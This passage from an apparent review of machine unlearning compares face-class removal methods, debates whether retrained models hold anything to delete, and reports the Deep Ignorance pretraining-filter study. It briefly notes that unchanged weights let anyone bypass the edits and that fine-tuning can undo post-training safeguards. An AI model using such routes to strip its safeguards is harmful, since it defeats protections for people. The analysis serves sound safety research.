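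Checking the head's prediction means the service has to recognise the woman in order to hide her, so it must keep a working classifier for her face. ERASE also keeps the centre and spread of her features, which come from the photographs she wanted deleted. ESC, POUR-P, SCOPE and ERASE all leave the extractor's weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can skip the edit and use the original features. These methods suit a service that keeps its network private, but they can't protect her once the weights are public.

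### Whether a retrained model has anything left to delete

Jeon and colleagues define strong unlearning as making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forgotten data. By that definition, a retrained model has nothing left to delete. In the face example, the customer supplies the woman's photographs and name, and the network supplies only a general ability to describe faces. It would do the same for a stranger it had never trained on, and it would be odd to say it remembered the stranger.

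Lee and colleagues accept part of this argument. They treat the retrained model as ideal for hiding which pictures were in the training data, but they object that people also care about what others can do with the model. The two sides therefore disagree more about what a deletion request should achieve than about what retrained networks contain.

The reply is right about influence removal. Class removal is closer to restricting what a service offers, sometimes for good reasons, such as a person's objection to being identified. But the two goals can conflict. ERASE needs a classifier that recognizes the woman in order to hide her, and a service that retrains without her pictures loses that classifier. If the service keeps it, it hasn't removed the influence of her data.

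Leaving data out may work better for specific facts than for visual classes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text with possible harmful uses from the training data and pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew little about the missing topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also strongly resisted relearning during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of related text. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after training. An image network can describe a ship with features learned from trucks and birds, but a language model can't work out an arbitrary fact from unrelated ones. Facts that follow from other facts may be harder to keep out, especially of models that reason better than these did. The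 filtered models could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt, much as a probe given labelled examples can separate ships using a retrained image network's features.
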